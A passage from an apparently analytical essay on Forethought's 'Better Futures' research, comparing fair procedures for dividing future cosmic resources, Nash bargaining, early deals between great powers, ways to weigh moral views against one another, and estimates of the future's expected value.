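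His own figures are less reassuring than this suggests. He puts the average surviving future at around 0.1. If bads have a weight of ten, spending 1% of resources on them would subtract another 0.1, bringing the average to zero, unless his figure already allows for this. Halving that 1% would add about as much value as raising the average from 0.10 to 0.15. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them very unlikely.

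## Which fair procedures preserve the most value, and when should they be used?

A threat works by making a breakdown in talks worse for its target, so people resist threats better if they have something to fall back on. The procedure for dividing resources largely determines what they can fall back on, and it also determines whether a group needs anyone's permission to use its share. The table compares six procedures that people might call fair.

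| Procedure | Who gets what | What a minority may do with its share | Views that lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares with resale | The same amount for each person, which people can then buy and sell | Use it freely or sell it | Linear views with few supporters and little to offer sellers |
| Auction | Whoever bids most | Use it freely or sell it | Views common among poor people |
| First claim | Whoever arrives first | Whatever it can defend | Views that spend on anything besides expansion |
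| Majority rule | Whatever the majority decides | Only what the majority allows | Minorities whose best goods the majority dislikes |
| Proportional shares | Each group, according to its size | Use it as the group decides, usually without selling | Small groups with linear views |
| Nash bargaining | Whatever division gives the largest product of gains | Whatever the agreement says | Groups with a weak fallback, and linear views that face many separate parties |

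### Shares, sales and bids

In a hundred-person version of the opening case, one person is a total utilitarian and the rest are content with a good society close to home. Equal shares give the utilitarian 1% of the galaxies, but she might end up with far more if the others sell. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth because most owners would rather have his money, although some museums and sentimental collectors won't sell.

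However, the utilitarian can trade only what she owns, which is 1% of all wealth if galaxies make up nearly all of it. She can trade safer, nearer or earlier resources for distant ones, but only up to the value of that share.

Fin Moorhouse discusses tradeable equal shares in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any work people can.) A state might give every citizen the same "star credit", a claim on some fraction of the stars it administers. Russia similarly gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously wealthy. Resale moves resources to whoever wants them most and can pay, and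 those buyers may not have good values.

Auctions allocate galaxies by money instead of head count. Suppose all hundred people are equally rich, and the utilitarian bids all her wealth while the others each bid a hundredth of theirs. She gets 1 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.01), or just over half of the galaxies. If one of the others also bids everything because he likes collecting galaxies, her share drops to about a third.

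People aren't equally rich. Billionaires hold about 4% of the world's wealth, so in an auction today a few thousand people could buy at least that share of the galaxies, and probably much more, since most people need their money for other things. If everyone got an equal share, those same few thousand would get less than a millionth of the galaxies. People treated auctioning US radio spectrum as a joke when someone first seriously proposed it, and an auction of stars may sound absurd too. The first spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones have raised tens of billions.

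Under proportional shares, each group controls resources according to its size, much as a party in parliament might control a matching part of the budget. The utilitarians again get 1%. Members usually can't sell their shares, which protects them from the Russian mistake but also prevents trades that could help a small linear group grow. Moorhouse suggests that even if nobody can own or transfer space, people could still trade political influence, for example by swapping votes.

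### First claim

Under first claim, whoever reaches a star system keeps it. The rule is the same for everyone, but some start far ahead. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Early arrivals could also take scarce orbital slots and build with material already in space.

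Giving resources to whoever claims them first rewards speed, whatever the winners want to do with them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one where competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. In space, people who use resources for art, worship or happy lives could gradually lose out to those who use everything to copy themselves and claim more territory.

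Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so large that local authorities can ignore their rivals. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them. If each had a 50% chance of failing, even given that the others had failed, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. Equal shares and auctions depend on the same conditions, because owning a star system means little if a faster group can take it.

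### Nash bargaining

In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains over the disagreement point as large as possible. If v₁ and v₂ are the values two parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one, they maximise

(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂).

Suppose that one party has a linear view and the other has the satiable function used earlier, V(s) = 1.01s/(s + 0.01), which gives about half of the maximum value from 1% of resources. Both get nothing if talks fail. If the satiable party receives a share s, the product is

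(1 − s) × 1.01s/(s + 0.01).

It peaks where s² + 0.02s − 0.01 = 0, so s is about 0.09. The linear party gets 91% of the resources and the satiable party gets 9%, and each achieves about 91% of its maximum value. An equal split would give the linear party 50% of its maximum value and the satiable party 99%. Compared with that, the linear party gains 41 percentage points and the satiable party loses 8.

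Nash bargaining gives two linear parties 50% each, because the product of their shares, s × (1 − s), is largest when s is one half. It can find a good compromise between compatible views, but it doesn't remove the conflict between incompatible ones.

The procedure's outcome depends heavily on what happens if talks fail and on how honestly the parties describe what they want. The table shows variations on the case with one linear and one satiable party. Percentages are shares of each party's maximum value.

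| Situation | Linear party | Satiable party |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining, both get nothing if talks fail | 91% | 91% |
| If talks fail, they fight for everything, and the satiable party has an 80% chance of winning | 81% | 96% |
| If talks fail, they split resources equally | 50% | 99% |
| Both get nothing if talks fail, but the satiable party successfully claims to be linear | 50% | 99% |

In the third row, no deal can improve on the fallback for both parties, because the model contains only one kind of resource and both always want more of it. So a law that guaranteed equal shares would leave the linear party with less than it would get if both sides started with nothing. If the fallback is a fight between two linear parties and one has an 80% chance of winning, they agree on an 80–20 split, which just reflects their relative strength. Tomasik also works out Nash solutions for his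 ecologists and animal welfarists, with an even balance of power and with an 80–20 one.

The last row shows why the parties might lie. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a different compromise rule for two parties and a way to carry it out. The two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose, a little like one child cutting a cake and the other picking a slice. The paper proves that this leads to the intended compromise if the players correctly foresee each other's choices. The proof doesn't cover the harder case in which people can hide what they want.

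The result also depends on whether the ninety-nine bargain as one party or as individuals. If they bargain as one satiable party, the utilitarian gets 91%. If they bargain individually, each needing a ninety-ninth as much as the group, the product has ninety-nine factors for them and one for her, so she gets about 39%. If the utilitarian's view is correct, this choice determines whether the future is mostly-great.

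*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the Nash product with the utilitarian sum of everyone's welfare. With one linear and one satiable party, maximizing the sum gives the same 91–9 split. With two linear parties, however, every division has the same sum, and counting one party's values slightly more heavily makes it best to give that party everything. The product still gives each party half. Rescaling a party's values doesn't change which division maximizes the product, so nobody has to decide whose values count for more.

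### Bargaining before or after people get rich

The same people can reach very different agreements depending on when they bargain. Forethought considers people whose private wants taper off but who also have another preference that doesn't, as in the quasilinear model. If they bargained now, a modest amount of ordinary goods might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods and only want more of what satisfies the other preference.

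The Nash product makes this effect surprisingly strong. Suppose the satiable party above also has a very faint linear wish, perhaps for ever more monuments. If it bargains while poor, its ordinary wants dominate and it settles for about 9% of resources. If it first gets rich some other way, it will keep its ordinary comforts even if talks fail, so they no longer count as a gain. Each unit of resources now adds only a tiny amount of value ε, so if the party's share is s, the product is ε × s × (1 − s). This peaks at a share of one half however small ε is. The linear party's share falls from 91% to 50% because the other side's faint wish now counts as much as a strong one would.

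If the linear party has the correct view, bargaining early is far better. But the other party may regret it, because people who bargain while poor may settle for goods they soon tire of and later discover that they would have liked galaxies too. Moorhouse shares this worry, especially if people can no longer earn back lost wealth through work.

Another of Forethought's arguments for acting early concerns reflection instead of wealth. Nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might now agree to follow the results of some widely endorsed process of reflection. They would be less willing to agree once they had reflected and knew whose values the process favoured.

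### When a majority bans the best things

Majority rule can destroy value without taking anyone's resources. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly but most people don't. In Will's summary of Forethought's essay, this is arguably a ban on the best goods money can buy, from a hedonist's perspective. Suppose supporters of the correct linear view are a minority of voters but have bought 51% of all resources. If the majority bans their ideal use of resources and the best legal alternative is a tenth as valuable, those supporters achieve 5.1% of the possible value instead of 51%. Voters can impose such a ban even if they only mildly dislike what they are banning, because each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. People may also vote to show loyalty to their social group.

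Voting works better for some questions than for others. Forethought distinguishes between giving people as much as possible of what they want and combining their best guesses about what is right. If 1,001 voters each have an independent 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is almost always wrong. If moral realism is true, Forethought expects the correct moral view to strike most people as alien, so voters may be more likely to be wrong than right about it.

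One possible solution is to give everybody a protected sphere. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen began from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal, because society should let you choose the colour of your walls, or sleep on your back, even if a "nosey" majority would prefer otherwise. He showed that even a very weak version of this liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which seems hard to reject and holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better.

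Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* discusses Sen's example of a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel, then notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

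- What the prude reads is his own business, so nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it.
- What the neighbour reads is his own business, so the neighbour reading the book is better than nobody reading it.
- Both prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too.

These judgements form a cycle, so no option is best. If both men exercise their rights, the neighbour reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

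*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes the paradox as an inconsistency between freedom, the weak Pareto principle and "universal domain", the requirement that the rule work whatever people happen to want. A standard solution drops universal domain by assuming that people don't have nosy preferences. That assumption is unrealistic for a pluralistic future, where a devout community may care deeply about the pleasure machines in somebody else's galaxy. Moral trade is another solution, since the two men could sign a contract in which the prude reads the book and the neighbour doesn't. Secure rights plus enforceable contracts therefore do better here than either rights or voting alone.

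But cruelty to animals or digital minds harms others, unlike a choice of wall colour, and a group that would give up anything to stop it is easy to threaten. Moorhouse suggests that rules could let people own resources freely but forbid uses that others regard as major harms or wrongs. If "others" means most voters, such a rule would let the majority ban the pleasure machines as well. A ban limited to suffering would forbid torture but leave unusual pleasures legal, though people would have to agree on which minds can suffer.

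### How many people should hold power?

When power is concentrated, those who bargain over the future may not include anyone who holds the correct view. If 1% of people hold it and rulers are picked at random, the chance that at least one ruler holds it is 1% with one ruler, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred and almost 100% with a thousand. If only one person in a million holds it, a 50% chance requires nearly 700,000 rulers.

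But spreading power makes the correct view more likely to be represented without increasing its expected share of resources. If 1% of people hold that view, choosing one ruler at random gives it a 1% chance of getting everything, while sharing power among everyone gives it 1% for certain. If value is linear in resources, the expected value is 1% of the maximum either way. The main benefit of spreading power is therefore that it leaves people to trade with, since trade could raise that 1% to perhaps 10% if most others have satiable preferences.

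Rulers also aren't a random sample of people. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, and that people who win total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to be worse than average. He added that dictators are less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. However, past dictators rose through intrigue and violence, so someone who gained power by controlling advanced AI might have a different character, though not necessarily a better one.

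There is a serious argument for having fewer actors, which MacAskill accepts isn't crazy. If any actor could cause a catastrophe, for instance by building an AI that escapes human control, each additional actor adds risk. If each of ten actors has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. As a compromise, MacAskill suggests that a coalition of democracies build advanced AI together. Any one of them might become authoritarian, but they are unlikely to all do so.

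Power can also be spread too widely. Millions of sovereign owners couldn't tax one another to fund moral public goods. Moorhouse notes that even when everyone would gain from a collective deal, any one person can hold out for better terms, and that coordination gets harder as the number of parties grows. So the best number of independent powers is probably between one and millions, but nobody has worked out where.

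### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Moorhouse argues that people should make some agreements early, because certain gains disappear once the future is less uncertain. For example, nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. The uncertainty he has in mind would end during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

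His most important example involves the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. Both powers value resources by their order of magnitude, using the function log₁₀(r), so the gamble is worth

0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 2,

which is the value of 100 units for certain. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

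The surplus is what remains after giving each side just enough to make it indifferent to the gamble. It is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 if it has a 99% chance. Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither side's chance is above about 92%. News may move the odds either way, but waiting for it reduces the surplus on average, because the surplus falls faster as the odds become more lopsided. Moorhouse concludes that both sides should prefer to make a deal as soon as possible.

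All of this surplus comes from the powers' dislike of risk. If they valued resources linearly, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each and a deal would gain them nothing. A deal also gains nothing on the correct-view reading if the correct view is linear and only one power holds it, because sharing gives a value of 0.5 for certain and racing gives an equal chance of 1 or 0. Sharing is then better only if the powers later trade or if the race itself would do damage. Moorhouse relies on possible trade when he says that even two competing systems would be better than one.

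Individuals could make early deals too. In one example, Annie and Bob will each get 100 units if space turns out to be valuable and 10 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't, so they agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the rich world and she will give him 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5. Deals like this give people with linear values more of the largest futures, and nobody is worse off by their own standards when they make the deal.

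People could also bet on which moral view is right. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular moral theory is correct, in which case resources can do a hundred times as much good as they ordinarily would. Ben doesn't care about the theory. Each has 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4. Ava can at most double her expected impact by trading with one equally rich partner. In a large market she can multiply it by about ten at most, because the outcome she is betting on has a 10% chance. Bets like this would give a theory's supporters more resources if it proved correct, but everyone would first have to agree on how to settle the question. Moorhouse proposes a trusted AI as the judge, although people would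 still have to negotiate which AI to use and how to word the question.

Enforcement is the weak point of the deal between the great powers, since no higher authority can punish a country that breaks it. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step while monitoring each other, or jointly build an impartial AI-controlled force. He says he is fairly unsure but more hopeful than not. For individuals, courts generally won't enforce promises of income from contracts that don't yet exist. He would limit early deals by testing people's understanding, allowing badly misjudged agreements to be cancelled and capping how much anyone can stake, such as at 10% of their future claim.

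### Would one shared system be better?

Forethought and finm (2026) posted a short version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* online, and replies questioned whether the universe should have two camps at all. One commenter, OscarD, feared war, threats and wasteful competition between them. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its decisions. He thinks moral trade is easier within a single agent that is uncertain about morality than between two agents. The powers could even agree on how to teach the system ethics and then let it decide for itself. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so both might expect to gain.

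This would remove much of the risk from threats and the problem of enforcing a deal. But an error in the system's moral education would affect everything, with no rival society to show what had gone wrong. Michael Dickens objected that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested fixing only general principles of exchange now and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. He doubted that anyone has yet identified which deals would be wise.

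Competition might also derail the reflection people need to discover better values. If rival groups use AI to persuade more effectively than any human can, persuasion might replace the arguments through which people have made moral progress. A single wise authority could protect reflection, but it would face little outside pressure to stay wise.

MacAskill's viatopia is a good starting point for society, so aiming for it avoids choosing a final arrangement. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares this to lost hikers who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground. He rejects aiming at a fixed utopia because past utopias look dystopian to later generations. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since a society facing many enormous problems at once needs a way to rank them. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs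 includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, open options, and decision-making that helps better arguments win and people realise what they value.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compared viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which established a process of deliberation that left room for experiment. A viatopia has to keep its options open but also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and these aims can conflict. An early treaty that divides the galaxies forever gives up options for stability, while a temporary one keeps them open but may encourage a race before it expires. Moorhouse's example of a compromise is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove.

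### Why not seek power instead?

Someone with unusual values might wonder why they should accept any of these procedures. If mostly-great futures are a narrow target and other people won't come to share one's values, a fair share may be worth almost nothing. It would seem better to gain as much power as possible. Forethought replies by separating three possibilities:

- No convergence: even under good conditions, almost nobody ends up agreeing with anyone else about what is best.
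- Human convergence: humans mostly come to agree with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally don't agree with them.
- Broad convergence: a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems come to agree.

Forethought thinks human convergence is commonly believed but implausible, because whatever made humans converge would probably make other minds converge too. The remaining possibilities are broad convergence and no convergence, and the case for seeking power is strongest under no convergence.

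Suppose there is no convergence and you have a billionth of all power. Perhaps, because of luck and trade, the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If a lifetime of seeking power makes you a hundred times more powerful, the future's value rises to about a millionth. Now suppose there is broad convergence, the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving future is worth 0.1. Raising the chance of survival to 80.001% adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or a millionth. Forethought thinks a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that. If so, they should act mainly as if broad convergence were possible, which doesn't require power over others.

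The comparison assumes that the two possibilities are about equally likely. For someone who thinks no convergence is a hundred times more likely, the required improvement in survival is one part in a thousand, which few people could hope to achieve. On the other hand, seeking power works only if others don't do the same. Shares of power add up to one, so if many people try to increase theirs, most of the effort cancels out.

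MacAskill gives a further reason, which the essay calls much more debatable. He expects to care more about the outcome if there is broad convergence, because he thinks reflection would then be more likely to give him strong preferences about the whole cosmos. Without convergence, he expects his values to stay closer to common sense, and a fair share of resources might satisfy them quite easily.

In a footnote, Forethought concedes that its main argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful. Someone with 1% of all power who could gain the rest would raise the future's value by their own standards from about 0.01 to 1, far more than they could by making everyone slightly safer. A fair procedure most needs the consent of these people, but the argument gives them no reason to accept one.

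## Is a share of the best achievable value the right test?

Anyone who rejects a fair procedure because it yields too little by their own standards is assuming that those standards are right. People who aren't sure have to judge a future by several moral views at once. In the example from Moorhouse and MacAskill that gave common-sense utopia an average of 0.53, the three equally likely views are all utilitarian. On the unbounded view, value has no limit in either direction. On the two-sided view, it has both a ceiling and a floor. On the ceiling-only view, it has the same ceiling but can fall without limit. Their example gives four outcomes these values:

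| Outcome | Unbounded | Two-sided | Ceiling-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average of 0.53 depends on scoring the best feasible future as 1 on each of the three views, which none of them requires. If two people each rate films from 0 to 10, we can't tell from their ratings which of them cares more about films. Similarly, each moral view determines how its own differences in value compare with one another, but not how large they are compared with the differences on another view.

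Suppose the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters k times as much on the unbounded view as on each of the others. Common-sense utopia is then worth

(0.0001k + 0.8 + 0.8) / (k + 2).

This is 0.53 when k is 1, 0.50 when k is 1.2, 0.13 when k is 10 and less than 0.02 when k is 100. If the stakes are just over 20% higher on the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is no longer mostly-great.

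### Putting moral views on one scale

Most ways of choosing k take the gap between two outcomes and assume that it matters equally on every view. The 0.53 comes from using the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. Range normalisation uses the gap between the worst and best feasible futures, and another method uses the gap between the worst feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better, so any familiar benefit, such as curing a disease, became a tiny fraction of the gap. Anyone using one of these methods would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former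 weight in everyday choices. It seems absurd that a moral view should stop mattering because more turns out to be at stake on it.

The table has the same problem. Common-sense utopia contains the same hundred billion happy people whichever view is right, yet its share of the best achievable value is 8,000 times as large on the views with a ceiling as on the unbounded view. This is only because the best achievable value is so much higher if value is unbounded.

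Variance normalisation starts with a probability distribution over how things might go, rather than with two fixed outcomes. It assumes that the gap between the average outcome and one that is a standard deviation better matters equally on every view. The main argument for it is that no view then has higher stakes in general than the others. MacAskill has defended a related idea before. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on "variance voting" and another on comparing value across theories.

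Pairwise comparison looks for judgements that two views share. The unbounded and ceiling-only views both count every additional bad at full weight, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. The ceiling-only and two-sided views agree on every choice among futures better than extinction, so they plausibly agree on how good the best feasible future is. These two judgements put all three views on one scale. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the ceiling-only view, so if these are the same loss, one point on the unbounded view is worth 10,000 points on either of the others.

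Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst, their example gives the results below. In each row, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

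| Gap that matters equally on every view | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| None (pairwise comparison) | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction because a 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 points on the ceiling-only view. In the last row, the upside-focused option is about ten times as good as the safety-focused option because the unbounded view outweighs the other two.

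Variance normalisation has no row because it requires a distribution over outcomes, which the example doesn't supply. With their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options about equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. But other assumptions can easily reverse the ranking. Suppose the prior probabilities are 1% for the best feasible future, 50% for common-sense utopia and 0.1% for the worst feasible future, with extinction taking up the rest. The safety-focused option is then worth 0.20 and the upside-focused one 0.34. If the worst future's probability is 0.01% instead, the upside-focused option falls to −0.20, because dystopia is then so far from typical outcomes on the ceiling-only view that a 10% chance of it looks far more serious.

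Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the subject as thorny and draw only limited conclusions. Under both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison, the stakes of reaching the best feasible future are highest on the unbounded view, so someone unsure between bounded and unbounded views should be closer to fussy than to easygoing.

This argument supports the direction of the adjustment better than its size, and a large adjustment has an awkward result. On the pairwise scale, if someone thinks the unbounded view is only 1% likely, that view still accounts for about 99% of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. Many people put a ceiling on value so that tiny chances of enormous prizes don't determine their choices, but here a small chance that there is no ceiling would determine them.

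Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a counterargument in a footnote. If supporters of each view could bargain before learning what the world was like, supporters of the unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinite amounts. They would give up influence here to get it, so the unbounded view should have very little weight in our decisions. The footnote gives no way to weigh this against the other methods.

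The choice of method matters less for a future that does well on every view. If a future is worth at least 0.9 on each view, any weighted average is at least 0.9. An example of a future that does well on every view is the division in which the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy. If the stakes are ten times higher on the utilitarian view, the average for equal shares without trade falls from about 0.5 to 0.1, but the average for that division stays close to 1. People who can't decide how to compare moral views therefore have an extra reason to want groups to trade. This reason doesn't hold if trade brings threats. On the ceiling-only view, even a 0.1% chance of the worst feasible future lowers expected value by ten times the value of the best one.

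### How good is the future likely to be?

MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, has risen from under 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* to between 5% and 10%. Forethought reports the change but gives no calculation. The numbers are one philosopher's informed judgement on a question with no data, and nobody will be able to check them.

An average of 7% could also mean either that there is a 7% chance of a perfect future and a 93% chance of a nearly worthless one, or that every surviving future will be worth 7% of the best achievable one. In the first case, almost everything depends on a few decisive choices, while in the second, small improvements in the ordinary course of events would be worth making.

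To compare two people's estimates, we need to know which scale each used. If survival always led to common-sense utopia, someone who divides their credence as in the example would put the expected value of the future at 0.53 on the extinction-to-best scale and 0.0003 on the pairwise scale. Two people could therefore agree completely about what will happen and which moral views are plausible, and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about 2,000.

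Rival estimates are hard to find. The Effective Altruism Forum spent a week on Forethought's series in April 2026, and *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was "similarly pessimistic" but reluctant to give a number, because they didn't know how to quantify the expected value of the future. They thought such pessimism was a reason to pause AI development immediately, to give people time to work on making the future better.

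MacAskill mainly uses the estimate to compare making every surviving future perfect with removing every risk to survival, and a rough estimate is enough for that. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the surviving futures gains 36 times as much as removing the risks if those futures average 10% of the best achievable value, 76 times as much if they average 5%, and 396 times as much if they average 1%. Removing the risks would gain more only if the average were above 80%. But these are the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody knows how to do. MacAskill isn't confident that improving futures should take priority, because it may be much harder.

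The estimate is also an average over all surviving worlds, which may be the wrong figure for judging efforts to prevent extinction. A world that survives only because someone stopped a catastrophe is probably less well coordinated than one that was never in danger, so its future is likely to be worse. If surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average but only 0.05 in the worlds that needed saving, saving those worlds achieves half as much as the average implies.

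### If the future is bad on balance

Some critics accept the scale but doubt that humanity's future has positive value on it. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* questions the common assumption that human survival and expansion into space have highly positive expected value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers how far humanity's continued existence is morally desirable. One reason for doubt is how people treat animals, which may also suggest that they would mistreat any digital minds they came to see mainly as tools.

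The lottery that defines the scale has to change for these futures, because a future worse than extinction is also worse than any gamble between extinction and something good. Instead, we can look for the gamble between the bad future and the best feasible one that is exactly as good as extinction. If the best future has probability p in that gamble and the bad one is worth v, then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × v = 0, so v = −p/(1 − p).

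A bad future is worth −1 if a 50% chance of the best feasible future is just enough to make up for a 50% chance of the bad one. It is worth −9 if a 90% chance of the best feasible future is needed to make up for a 10% chance of the bad one.

If the average surviving future is negative, survival lowers expected value. With an 80% chance of survival and an average of −0.05, removing every risk of extinction would lower expected value by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Raising the average from −0.05 to 0 would add 0.04. So this objection reverses the case for protecting survival but not the case for improving the future. It also matters more, then, whether a fair pluralistic future would protect beings who have no share of their own.

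A participant in the April discussion made a milder objection. If people can redesign themselves and their descendants, and competition selects which beliefs survive, future people will be very different from us. The participant inferred that we should expect the future to be neutral, neither good nor bad. Moorhouse replied that several positions could still justify optimism:

- Someone may want whatever is ultimately valuable, and trust future people to find it.
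- Someone may want what they would value after ideal reflection, and expect the future to develop in much the same direction.
- Someone may care mostly about their own corner of the universe and ask only that the rest contain nothing morally repugnant.
- What someone values may cost very little by other people's standards, and the reverse, so that trade can satisfy everybody.

The last two could describe people who would be content in a fair pluralistic future. Moorhouse thinks the *Better Futures* series makes all four look less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

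### A tiny fraction can still be wonderful

Moorhouse also thinks that describing a future as a share of the best one can make people feel wrongly gloomy about it. A future with a tiny fraction of the best achievable value sounds barren. But even without any pain or harm, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and the good things in it would still be real. With twelve times today's population, and people on average five times as well off, common-sense utopia would contain sixty times as much human wellbeing at any moment as today's world, yet on a linear view both would have almost none of the best achievable value.

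This corrects a misunderstanding of the scale but doesn't change how it ranks options. If a wonderful world is worth 0.00001, a gamble with a one in ten thousand chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is ten times as good. Someone who finds that unbelievable may decide that value has a ceiling, which would change the numbers. Or they may accept the ranking but still refuse to risk everyone's life on the gamble, which the scale allows. MacAskill adds that special obligations to people alive today generally favour reducing the risk of extinction.

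Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. People on the hedonic treadmill think one more improvement would make life almost perfect, then raise their standards once they get it. People imagining the future may make the same mistake about whole societies. However, the treadmill can also weaken Moorhouse and MacAskill's case. If people want more no matter what they have, that desire is poor evidence of how much more value there is to gain.

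### Aiming at the best or improving from here

Another participant in the April discussion agreed that near-best futures are a narrow target but doubted that people should aim at one. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared reaching eutopia to sailing to a distant island. The participant suggested thinking of society as the ship, already drifting through better and worse waters, and asked how to improve it so that it reliably moves towards the better ones. According to the series, people who aim for the island will probably miss it. Improving the ship probably won't get them there either, but it brings benefits along the way.

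Gerald Gaus makes a more general version of this argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He compares the search for a just society to exploring rugged ground, where heading for the highest peak may mean walking down a nearby hill. People know the nearby ground much better than the distant peak. A society that gives up improvements it understands for the sake of an ideal may lose them and then discover that it was wrong about the ideal.

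Suppose step-by-step reform would reliably produce a future worth 0.06, while a more radical path would produce one worth 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.01 if it fails. The radical path has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 5.6%. Nobody could estimate that chance accurately enough to tell 3% from 8%, and Gaus argues that such estimates get worse the further the ideal is from the society people know. Someone who accepts the scale completely may therefore still do better by choosing reform.

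The definition of a mostly-great future doesn't rule this out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the 0.5 threshold isn't special, and that going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. Every improvement counts on this scale. The objection applies to treating a great future as the only goal worth pursuing.

In his reply, Moorhouse accepted much of this. He agreed that the strategy with the best chance of a great future might be a bad one, for instance if it meant giving all power to one group and hoping it chose well. He regarded making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, which can fail just as Maxipok can. He also sympathised with people who would refuse a long shot even if it had the highest expected value. He hoped that the two approaches would mostly support compatible actions in practice, since both count against concentrating power.

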